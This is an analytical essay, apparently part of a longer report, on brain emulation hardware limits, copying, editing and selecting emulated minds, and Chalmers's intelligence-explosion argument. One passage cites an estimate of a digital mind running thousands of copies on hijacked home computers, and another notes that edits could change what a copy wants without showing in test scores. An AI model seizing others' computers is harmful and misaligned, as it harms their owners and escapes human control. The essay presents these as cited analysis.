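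According to the roadmap, a spiking model of a human brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time, so the cluster could run 200 at once. An electrical model that includes the neurons' branches needs 10^22 FLOP/s, so the cluster could run only one, at a fiftieth of real-time speed. A chemical model, the most detailed of the levels the Oxford workshop favoured, would need 10^25 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts (2015).

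Comparing the brain with existing artificial systems gives a much lower figure. A report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts, distinguishes two of the ways to estimate the brain's computing power. The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to match its performance. The functional method finds a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do, and scales up from there. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Eric Drexler made functional comparisons and concluded that machines of about 10^15 FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. His figure applies to brain-like AI, not to emulations.

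| Estimate | FLOP/s for one brain in real time | What 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s could run |
|---|---|---|
| Functional comparison (Drexler) | 10^15 or less | at least 200,000 in real time |
| Spiking model | 10^18 | 200 in real time |
| Electrical model with branches | 10^22 | one, at 1/50 of life speed |
| Chemical model | 10^25 | one, at 1/50,000 of life speed |

In the bottom row of the table, one simulated second takes about 14 hours. The times vary because researchers don't yet know how much detail a copy needs, and they can't find that out by buying more chips.

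The roadmap's spiking estimate also contains an arithmetic error. Its inputs are 10^15 synapses, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 operations a second, not 10^18. Correcting this would cut the number of emulations from 200 to 20. Using CerebroSim's 10^14 synapses would bring the product back to 10^18, but that is a low count for a human brain. A fair estimate is a few times 10^18, or between 20 and 200 emulations.

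The roadmap also underestimated cost. Its more optimistic projection was that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019. The American supercomputer El Capitan passed that speed in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million.

### Memory and communication

All these estimates count arithmetic, which is no longer the main obstacle. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing power to be a harder problem than memory. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. They consider memory and those links the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

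Memory sharply limits how many emulations the cluster in the worked example can run. The roadmap allows 8 bytes per synapse, four to record where the connection goes and four for its current state. With 10^15 synapses, one emulation needs 8,000 terabytes. That is more than El Capitan's 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, although El Capitan computes fast enough. Chips of the kind in the example typically have about 80 gigabytes each, so 200,000 of them hold 16,000 terabytes, enough for two emulations, or for 20 at CerebroSim's lower synapse count. Copies of the same brain could share the record of where connections go, at least until learning changed it, but this would at best roughly double the number of emulations.

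Chips also have to move data. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Fudan simulation took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. If arithmetic were the only limit, one second of activity should have taken about four seconds to compute, given the machine's theoretical peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s and the roadmap's count of operations per synapse.

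The delay comes largely from the brain's wiring. Each neuron sends spikes to targets scattered across the machine, so processors spend much of their time waiting for small pieces of data. Lu and colleagues tested this with an artificial brain in which each small block connected only to its two neighbours, and it ran much faster than a model with realistic wiring. Feng and colleagues found the same problem on LineShine, where the average message is 357 bytes and, sent alone, would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Their software bundles messages to avoid this, but CerebroSim still sustained only about 1% of the peak arithmetic speed of the processors it ran on.

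We can use the Fudan timings to roughly correct the example. The cluster has about 14 times as many chips as the Fudan machine, and a current chip reads memory about three times as fast, so the cluster could move data nearly 50 times as quickly. If data movement were the only limit on speed, the cluster would run one Fudan-style brain at between 40% and 75% of a living brain's speed, compared with the 200 brains at full speed in the original calculation. Better software could make up much of the difference, as could neuromorphic chips that keep memory next to the circuits that use it.

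A brain model that runs slowly would also learn slowly. At the Fudan machine's speed, it would need 65 to 119 years to gain one year of experience. Zanichelli and colleagues judge a human emulation to be within reach of the largest clusters in some scenarios, but those scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, so the emulations could not form new memories.

### Bigger memories and tireless minds

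Bostrom's list also includes storage. People can hold only four or five items in working memory at once, and on one estimate an adult brain stores about a billion bits over a lifetime, far less than a smartphone. He expects digital minds to have larger working memories, which might let them intuitively grasp relationships that people have to work through step by step.

Running on a computer would not by itself improve an emulated person's memory. The computer's memory would hold the state of the synapses, but the person would have no more access to it than people have to the state of their own synapses. On the figures above, the computer would need millions of times more storage to run the brain than the brain uses for everything it remembers. The emulated person could search files and take notes very quickly, but would still forget a phone number while dialling it. A larger working memory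 would require changing the brain's design.

Microprocessors don't tire, but a faithful copy of a brain that tires after a few hours will tire as well. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes a workaround that Carl Shulman proposed. The owners save a copy of the emulation when it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete the tired version and start again from the saved copy.

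Restarting an emulation from the same saved state each day would suit short, separate jobs such as answering questions or checking documents. It would work poorly for research, because each restart erases what the emulation has just learned. The emulation could leave itself notes, but it would never build up the familiarity with a problem that often leads to a solution. Deleting it every evening also raises an ethical question if it is conscious.

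Ageing is easier to escape, since a model can leave out the biological processes that cause it. But an emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would live through 80 years in about a month, and nobody knows how a human mind would cope with several centuries of memories.

### Copies

A human expert takes decades to raise and train. Sotala puts the cost of raising an American child to 18 at $216,000 to $252,000, before any professional training. Once one emulated expert exists, another costs only the hardware to store and run it. Moving 800 terabytes over a connection as fast as one LineShine node's would take a little over an hour. Robin Hanson, an economist whose work Sotala cites, argued that employers would keep making copies until a copy's wage fell to the cost of running it.

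Copying is the most certain of these advantages because it requires neither faster chips nor an understanding of the brain, but it does require enough hardware. Sotala estimated that a digital mind might run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked home computers, assuming that each copy needed only 10^13 FLOP/s. At the roadmap's figure of 10^18 FLOP/s, those computers together could not run even one copy.

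Copies of one person should also work together well. Bostrom calls a group of near-identical minds with a common goal a "copy clan", and expects it to avoid much of the conflict that slows human organisations. Sotala adds that copies would misunderstand each other less, because they attach the same meanings to words. But Bostrom does not expect the first emulations to exchange memories directly, because brains that have learned different things don't store memories in a common format. If a hundred copies spent a week reading different books, each would have to tell the others what it had learned, much as people do.

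The owners could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Computing power that runs 200 emulations in real time could instead run one emulation 200 times as fast, if the computation can be divided finely enough. This is useful when each step of a task depends on the one before.

### What speed and numbers can't do

An emulation sped up a thousandfold would do a year of thinking in about nine hours. Sotala points out that even a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

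A sped-up emulation would still have to wait for the rest of the world. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute wait for a colleague's answer would feel like a week, and a one-day experiment like almost three years. A real robot body would seem frozen, so the emulation would have to spend most of its time in a virtual world. The roadmap estimates that running a convincing one in real time would take only several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would take.

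Amdahl's law, which Sotala uses for computer programs, shows how much the waiting costs. If a fraction f of a project is thinking, and thinking becomes n times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a model thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, a project that is half thinking finishes only about twice as fast. One that is 90% thinking finishes about ten times as fast, and one that is 99% thinking about 91 times as fast. Pure mathematics and programming would gain most. A drug trial would gain little, because patients would still take just as long to recover or fall ill. Making chips also involves physical steps that faster thinking doesn't speed up, which limits how quickly fast minds could build faster hardware for themselves. A faster researcher might need fewer experiments by planning them better, but would still need some.

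Extra copies run into a different difficulty. When many people estimate something independently, their errors tend to cancel out. Copies of one person share the same education, habits and blind spots, so many of their errors will point in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average judgement of N copies is only as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for copied minds, and it would fall as they gained different experience, but it would start out very high. Shared blind spots would also make the group easier to manipulate, since an argument that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest. Emulating many different people would help with both problems, at the price of some of the easy cooperation that Bostrom expects from a copy clan.

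Finally, some problems need a better method more than they need additional time. Suppose solving a puzzle means making a series of yes-or-no choices, with no way of telling whether they were right until the end. Each extra choice doubles the number of possibilities, so a mind that works a thousand times faster can handle puzzles only about ten choices longer in the same time. A person who notices a pattern in the puzzle may not have to search at all. A faster mind would have more time to notice the pattern, but if the pattern is beyond the person it was copied from, more time may not be enough.

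Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. On that problem, the 2003 algorithms running on a 1988 computer would have been about 43 times faster than the 1988 algorithms running on a 2003 computer.

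## Could the brain's design be improved, and not only its speed?

Faster hardware and extra copies do not change how an emulated person thinks. To solve problems the person could not solve even with unlimited time, the model's owners would have to change its design, meaning how many neurons it has, how they connect and learn, or which specialised circuits they form. No working human emulation exists to test this on, so the evidence comes from evolutionary biology and measurements of living brains, and the rest is calculation from assumed numbers.

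### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent, and intelligence helped them survive and raise children, the change should have spread long ago. Since it hasn't, perhaps no such change exists, or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

If an intervention would improve people, why have they not already evolved that way? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They meant it for medical enhancements such as drugs, and made it deliberately hard to meet. Doctors often fail even to repair the body, so anyone who hopes to improve a healthy organ needs a specific reason to expect success. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of reason: conditions have changed, people want something other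 than what evolution favoured, or evolution could not have produced the improvement.

The most obvious change since the brain evolved is in the supply of energy. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a larger or more active brain could easily have used more energy than its benefits justified. A brain model runs on electricity and doesn't share its supply with a heart or a gut, so its owners can add neurons whenever the results justify the cost of the electricity. Birth also limited brain size, because walking upright restricts the width of the birth canal and therefore the size of a newborn's head. Caesarean sections have partly removed that limit for people, and it doesn't apply to software.

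The demands on the brain have changed too. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, points out that our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, but not to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Evolution has also done little to select specifically for literacy or formal mathematics. A brain might therefore gain in abstract reasoning by giving up some of the cortex it uses for smell, navigation or detecting motion. A model that worked in a virtual office would need those abilities even less than a person would.

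Another reason is that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while the owners of a brain model might want mathematical ability or long-term memory far beyond what helped anyone raise children. This reason doesn't apply to traits that people and natural selection favour equally, such as good eyesight.

Finally, some improvements could not have evolved. Organisms can use only materials that living cells can make. Bacteria can produce microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into a continuous piece of metal, so brains use axons, which carry signals far more slowly than wires. This is a greater disadvantage in larger brains, where signals have farther to travel. If a brain doubled in volume and kept its shape, it would be about 26% wider, and signals crossing it at the same speed would take about 26% longer. In a brain model, the delay between two neurons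 is a number in the software. Designers could add neurons without changing the existing delays, provided the hardware delivered messages in time.

Natural selection also works through small steps, each of which has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it occurs. Bostrom and colleagues give the appendix as a possible example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually. Similarly, there could be changes to the brain that would help if made together, although each would do harm alone. Useful mutations also spread slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. An engineer could make several changes to a brain model at once and install them in every copy the same day.

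These replies are stronger for a brain model than for living people, since the model isn't limited by food, birth or biological materials. But they show only that better designs may exist, not how to find them. They also don't justify every change. Sleep saves energy, but it has other functions that biologists poorly understand, so a designer who removed it because electricity is cheap might also remove something the brain needs for learning.

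A good reply must also explain why evolution didn't produce the ability in another way. Evolution could not have made silicon chips, but that doesn't explain why people can hold only four or five items in working memory. Ordinary neurons might have been able to hold ten, so there may be an advantage to holding fewer.

### What an improvement might cost

Some changes that improve memory look easy to make. In 1999, researchers produced mice with better memories by increasing the activity of genes for NMDA receptors. If such a simple change were purely beneficial, we would expect some natural population to have it, but none is known to. One likely explanation is that better memory makes something else worse.

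The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Yet he complained that he was bad at remembering faces. He noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different to him. Forgetting details may help other people see what stays the same. People with a large working memory do better on many tests, but when they concentrate on one voice, they often fail to hear someone else say their name.

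Other abilities work best at a moderate setting. Suppose that working on a task for t seconds earns a reward of 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that each extra second earns less than the one before, and that switching to a new task takes 5 seconds. The average reward per second is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is highest when the worker switches after about 3 seconds. A worker who stays on each task for 10 seconds earns about a third less. The numbers differ for real tasks, but many have the same pattern, so an edit that only increased focus could easily make a mind less productive. Findings on attention drugs are consistent with this. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in participants with lower IQs.

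Abilities may also compete for the same resources. Suppose a brain divides a fixed amount of tissue between abilities A and B, and performance at each is the square root of its share. An even split gives each ability a score of 0.71 and produces the highest possible total. If A's share rises to 80%, A gains 0.19 but B loses 0.26. Once natural selection has found the best balance, shifting tissue either way lowers the total.

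This result assumes that A and B matter equally. For an owner who values A twice as much as B, the 80–20 split is best. The owner could also run several copies of the model and tune each for different work. A skull doesn't limit the model's size either, and under the same formula, doubling the amount of tissue would raise both abilities by 41%. The trade-offs that limit a single living brain are therefore less of a problem for a group of edited copies. But moving resources around can't produce a mind that beats the best humans at nearly every task, because that requires more resources or a better way of using them.

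### Does a bigger brain think better?

The most obvious way to give a brain model more resources is to add neurons. In the passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom notes that human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and argues that minor changes in volume and wiring can have major consequences. Sotala cites research that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence across species. But species differ in many other ways, such as humans' language and long childhood, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in ability comes from the number of neurons.

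Comparisons between people avoid many of these differences. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of brain volume and intelligence, covering more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of r = 0.24. Brain volume is therefore associated with about 6% of the variation in test scores (0.24 squared).

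The correlation is well established but modest, though earlier estimates were higher. The first study to use MRI scans found a correlation of 0.51 in healthy men, and a 2005 meta-analysis found 0.33. Pietschnig and colleagues concluded that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the published results. They also repeated their analysis with many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable choices gave 0.26 or less. Bostrom and colleagues use about 0.4, which is above this whole range. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

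The link between brain size and intelligence may be partly causal. Parents pass on their gene variants more or less at random, so researchers can use the variants as a natural experiment, a method called Mendelian randomization. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (2021) linked genes for a larger head in infancy to better performance on intelligence tests. In the preprint *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) used data from 11,289 people and found the strongest effect in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. A larger surface area there predicted higher intelligence.

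The method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through the trait in question. This is doubtful for brain size, because a gene that enlarges the brain may also change its wiring or chemistry. So even good genetic evidence can't show that extra neurons alone would help.

It is tempting to use the correlation to predict what a doubled brain could do. IQ tests are scaled so that one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. The predicted gain is then

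gain = r × 15 × (increase in volume ÷ standard deviation of volume)

If the standard deviation of brain volume is 10% of the average, a brain of twice the average volume would be 10 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, the predicted gain is 36 IQ points. With the lowest and highest estimates of the correlation, 0.10 and 0.37, the predicted gains are 15 and about 56 points. If the standard deviation is 8%, the central prediction rises to 45 points.

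None of these predictions is reliable, because a doubled brain is far outside the data. If brain volume follows a bell curve, the largest brain among 26,000 people should be about 4 standard deviations above average, or 40% larger, and the largest among everyone alive should be a little over 6 above. A doubled brain would be 10 above, and the formula assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line that far. It could level off well before then, or reverse.

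Even within the normal range, evidence suggests that intelligence does not simply increase with brain size. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of structure and connectivity make up for the difference in size. If so, size is one of several ways to reach the same ability, and making a brain larger would not necessarily improve it.

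Adding neurons to an adult emulation also differs from growing a large brain. A person with a large brain had all of it during childhood, when experience shaped the connections. Neurons added later would have no useful connections, and a designer would have to decide where to attach them. If a brain of 86 billion neurons doubled in size and each neuron kept its 10,000 synapses, each neuron would connect to half as large a share of the brain. Keeping the same share would require 20,000 synapses per neuron, which would quadruple the total number of synapses and require roughly four times the computing power. The new neurons would also have to learn something useful without disrupting the circuits that already worked.

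A modeller could instead enlarge the brain while it was growing. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that slightly prolonging brain growth in infancy might improve human intelligence. A simulated infant brain could grow for longer and then learn as a child does. At a thousand times human speed, a 20-year upbringing would take about a week. But this would require an accurate model of brain development, which a scan of an adult brain doesn't provide.

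### Changing the settings

An editor could also keep the same neurons and change how they behave. Even a simple spiking neuron model has several settings, such as the threshold for firing and how fast voltage leaks away. A model that learns has more, including how much a synapse strengthens after use. Bostrom's example is making neurons in one area of the cortex more or less excitable to see what happens. This is easy in an emulation and very hard in a living brain. Sotala adds that an emulation might imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic engineering.

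Unlike a drug, a software edit can change one type of neuron in one region without touching the rest, and the experimenter can undo it completely. The experimenter can also put an unedited copy through exactly the same day to see what difference the edit made, which is a better control than any trial on living people has.

The difficulty is knowing which settings to change, and brain scans offer little guidance. Researchers have often looked for clues in functional connectivity, which measures how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* (2024) reports the strongest link between any such connection and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in three datasets:

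| People in the dataset | Strongest correlation with fluid intelligence |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0.21 |
| 3,928 | 0.12 |
| 32,725 | 0.07 |

The apparent effect shrank as the samples grew, which suggests that much of it was due to chance. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in scores.

Broader measurements have done little better. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (2024) found no consistent link, after accounting for brain volume, between general intelligence and measures of how efficiently the whole brain's network is organised. *Intelligence and cortical morphometry* (Lewis, Imani and Tohka, 2024) found that adding cortical thickness to brain volume did not reliably improve predictions of IQ.

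These results don't rule out useful edits. Each point in a brain scan averages the activity or structure of many neurons, and the important settings may be at a much finer scale. If so, designers will have to find them by experimenting on the emulation.

### Adding new modules

People recognise faces without effort but struggle with algebra, even though recognising a face takes an enormous amount of computation. Bostrom attributes this to the brain having dedicated circuits for vision but relying on slower, general-purpose thinking for algebra. An artificial mind could also have dedicated circuits, or modules, for engineering, programming or business strategy.

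Sotala describes an idea by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", a module that would process computer code much as the visual cortex processes light. The visual cortex lets people see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red lamps, because it picks out what stays the same when the lighting changes. A codic cortex would do this for changes in code, so it might perceive at once that two very different programs calculate the same series of numbers, which a human programmer has to work out line by line.

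A module could also handle long chains of calculation. Neurons are so slow that, by Bostrom's estimate, the brain can do little more than a hundred steps in sequence in under a second. A processor can do billions in that time, so a brain model that could call on one directly would combine human judgement with a kind of calculation no human brain can do.

Connecting the module to the brain would be difficult. An emulation with a calculator on its virtual desk would only be a faster version of a person using one. For the module to feel like vision, its output would have to reach the brain as patterns of spikes that the rest of the cortex could use. There is no standard code for these patterns, because each brain stores what it has learned in its own way. The brain might learn to interpret the new signals with practice, as a child learns to see, but an adult brain might not learn them as well.

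Someone would also have to design the module, which means knowing how to solve the problem it specialises in. Copying a brain doesn't provide that knowledge. If engineers could build a module that understood software better than any human, it might be more useful by itself than attached to an emulated person. Similarly, in the "digital sphinx" experiment, most of the skill of the worm and fly hybrid came from the added networks. A brain model with strong enough modules might outperform every human even if the brain itself had not improved.

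### Choosing the best of many copies

A method that Sotala takes from Carl Shulman needs less understanding of the brain. In its simplest form, the owners of an emulation would:

1. make 100 copies and edit each one slightly differently;
2. give all the copies the same tests;
3. keep the copy that does best, delete the others, and repeat the process with the winner.

Suppose the edits have no effect on average, and the copies' true abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 IQ points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of one round would gain about 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 points.

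This calculation assumes that the test measures ability perfectly. In practice, the top scorer is usually lucky as well as able. If luck adds as much variance to the scores as ability does, the scores have a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and the winner scores about 10.6 points above average. On average, half of this lead comes from luck, so the gain in ability is about 5.3 points.

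The gain is smaller still if 3 points is the spread of the copies' test scores rather than of their true abilities. The spread of true ability is then only 2.1 points, and the winner gains about 3.8 points. Experimenters could easily mistake the first spread for the second, because they would see only the scores.

Making more copies helps, but less each time. The following table assumes that the true spread is 3 points:

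| Copies tested | Winner's lead, in standard deviations | Gain with a perfect test | Gain if half the variance in scores is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 11.6 points | 8.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.6 points | 10.3 points |

A cluster of 200,000 chips can do enough arithmetic to run at most 200 spiking emulations in real time. Sotala mentions the possibility of millions of copies, but running even one million at once in real time would take at least 5,000 such clusters. With fewer clusters, the copies would have to take turns.

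Better tests may be a more efficient way to improve the result. An experimenter can return a copy to its saved state and test it again without it remembering the first attempt, which is impossible with a person. Testing each of 100 copies four times and averaging the scores would raise the expected gain from 5.3 to 6.7 points. Testing 400 copies once each would take the same computing and gain about 6.3 points.

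A few rounds of selection might be enough to pass the best human scores if the original person was exceptionally able. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that going from human-level AI to something better requires only a small, finite extension. Based on these numbers, selection could provide that extension.

But these numbers are optimistic, because most random changes to a complicated working system do harm, so the edited copies would probably be worse than the original on average. If the average loss was 5 points, the best of 100 copies, chosen with a perfect test, would be only 2.5 points better than the original. If the average loss was 10 points, even the best copy would be 2.5 points worse. Smaller edits should do less harm, but the copies would also differ less, so choosing the best one would gain less.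 If the brain is already at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse, testing more small changes won't help.

Gains from different rounds may not add up either. Suppose one round makes neurons in one region more excitable, and the next does the same in a neighbouring region. Each edit might help by itself, but together they could cause seizures. Two edits might also solve the same problem, in which case the second would add nothing. Ten rounds therefore may not produce ten times the gain of one, leaving aside whether improved minds would be better at improving themselves.

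The tests may be the most serious problem. Selecting copies by their scores favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the owners wanted it. An hour-long test might favour a copy that concentrates intensely for an hour but can't sustain a research project. Sotala proposes testing the copies intensively over an extended period, so that long-term problems have time to appear. This is sensible but would be slow unless the emulations ran much faster than a living brain. An edit could also change what the copy wants without affecting its score.

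Testing gets harder once the copies are better than the people who write the tests. Examiners can still recognise a correct proof they could never have found, because checking a proof is usually much easier than discovering it. They can't judge military strategy or political advice in the same way. Selection would therefore work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, and might produce a mind far better than humans in those fields but no better in others.

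### Is copying a brain a dead end?

In Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+, the method used to build the AI is crucial:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

The second and third premises follow from the definition of an extendible method, so only the first could be false. Human reproduction, for example, reliably creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that the children become geniuses. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that if emulation contributes to AI+, some other method will have to supplement it.

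In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulated people, the economist Robin Hanson also expects only modest improvements to their minds. Bostrom and Sotala place more weight on how easily people can edit software.

Chalmers and Sotala disagree less than it first appears. Chalmers accepts that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, but he counts this as a step beyond emulation. Sotala accepts that emulations may be harder to improve than an AI designed from scratch, especially if neuroscientists still don't understand the brain when the first emulations arrive. An AI's designers can make it easy to modify, and it may even be able to read its own design documents, which don't exist for the brain.

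Improving the brain's design therefore depends largely on how quickly an emulation would help people understand the brain. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that designing a mind better than our own would require complete knowledge of how our minds work. Chalmers replied that people could build an emulation by brute force, with little theory, and then experiment on it to learn the theory. This is plausible, because an emulation would remove many obstacles to neuroscience. Researchers could record every spike, silence any neuron, and run the same second of thought a thousand times with one change each time.

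Complete access to a brain emulation wouldn't guarantee that researchers understood it. They can inspect every number inside an artificial neural network, yet they still can't fully explain how large networks produce their answers. A human emulation would be at least as hard to interpret. Small improvements from tuning and selection could come soon after a working emulation, since they depend mainly on trial and error. A thorough redesign would probably require a much better theory of the brain.

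Chalmers also considers whether humans may be at a local maximum of intelligence, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He finds this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The wide range of human ability is some evidence that the average person is not at such a maximum, since better brains of the same general design clearly exist. It is much weaker evidence about the most able people, whom an improved brain model would have to surpass.

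Much of Chalmers's objection doesn't apply to brain-like AI. He expects that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, they will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The same should be true of a system that uses the brain's learning rules. Its designers could give it more neurons from the start, so that it learns to use them as it develops. They could also train many versions and compare the results. Developers have improved ordinary neural networks for years by making them larger and training them for longer.

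This advantage depends on the designers knowing why their system works. If they copied the layout of the cortex without understanding it, they would have many of the same problems as the owners of an emulation. They could make the system larger but wouldn't know which other parts had to change with it. The brain's learning rules might also work well only at roughly the brain's size and speed.

The main attraction of emulation is that a sufficiently accurate copy of a brain should be as intelligent as the original. Brain-like AI borrows only some of the brain's principles, so it might leave out an essential one and never reach human level. If emulation came first, researchers could remove one feature of the emulated brain at a time to see which ones intelligence depends on. They could then build a new system around those features, and it would be much easier to improve than the emulation.

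## Would each improvement make the next one easier?

Suppose an edited brain model became slightly better than any person at designing brain models. Its owners could have it design a successor, and have that successor design the next one. This could lead to a mind far beyond any human's or stop after a few small gains, depending on how much each improvement helped with the next.

### From a better machine to a far better one

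In a 1965 passage that Chalmers quotes, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the resulting rapid rise in ability an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

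Chalmers turns this into what he calls the amplification premise, which is that if there is AI+ (more intelligent than any human), there will soon be AI++ (far more intelligent). Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Each machine in the series will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something stops it.
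3. Enough of these steps add up to AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 depends on how we measure intelligence, because many small increases need not add up to AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If every machine were 10% more intelligent than its maker, reaching AI++ would take 49 generations. But he admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent.

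Step 2 is the most doubtful. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this, AI₁ could be more intelligent than its creator and still not know how to build AI₂. The thesis only has to hold within one family of designs, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

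The argument also works without any general measure of intelligence, as long as some skill helps a system build others with more of it. Programming is a plausible example. Other abilities would improve only if they were linked to that skill, so a series of machines might become extraordinary programmers without getting much better at making peace or judging character.

### Thinking faster and faster

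In a speed explosion, each machine designs a faster one, which need not be more intelligent in any other way. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the idea in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996 that he no longer endorses. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once machines running at human speed take over the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

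2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The first n doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so any number of doublings would take less than four years. Chalmers points out that if each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years.

A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion if the same mind kept thinking faster without becoming smarter. An intelligence explosion could also happen without a speed explosion, with each generation smarter than the last but taking just as long to develop.

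Physics rules out the infinite series. Chalmers names relativity, quantum mechanics and finite energy as limits, but adds that human thought is probably nowhere near them. One limit, on how far signals can travel, would probably start to matter around the twentieth doubling, which would have to take two minutes on a machine running about 524,000 times as fast as a person. By Bostrom's calculation, a brain running at that speed could be at most about three metres across and still work as a single unit. Ten doublings later, the maximum would be about three millimetres.

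Manufacturing would slow the series much sooner. Suppose that making each new generation of chips takes three months, however fast the designers think. The gaps between doublings then shrink towards three months instead of zero, so speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Progress would still be very rapid, since ten doublings would make the designers about a thousand times faster in about six and a half years, instead of just under four without the delay.

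### Growing, steady and fading gains

Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on whether each gain in ability produces an equal or larger gain in the next round. In the table below, every series starts with a gain of 10% and an ability of 1:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Successive gains | Ability after 5 rounds | Ability after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%… | 1.21 | 1.21 |
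| Equal | 10%, 10%, 10%… | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 1.2 times as large | 10%, 12%, 14.4%… | 2.00 | 9.53 |

The three series are indistinguishable after the first round. The fading series, Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, while the growing series passes 100 times its starting point in the fourteenth round.

Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers answered in his reply to critics that his definitions require every increase to be at least a fixed amount, δ. That makes the argument valid, but it doesn't show that later machines could achieve increases that large.

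Chalmers gives two reasons to expect that each improvement could make the next one easier. First, small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing comparable. Second, an intelligent designer can jump to a very different design that looks promising, instead of improving the current one bit by bit. The Turing example is weak because it compares two people at one moment, so we can't infer from it whether the next discovery gets harder as the easier ones run out.

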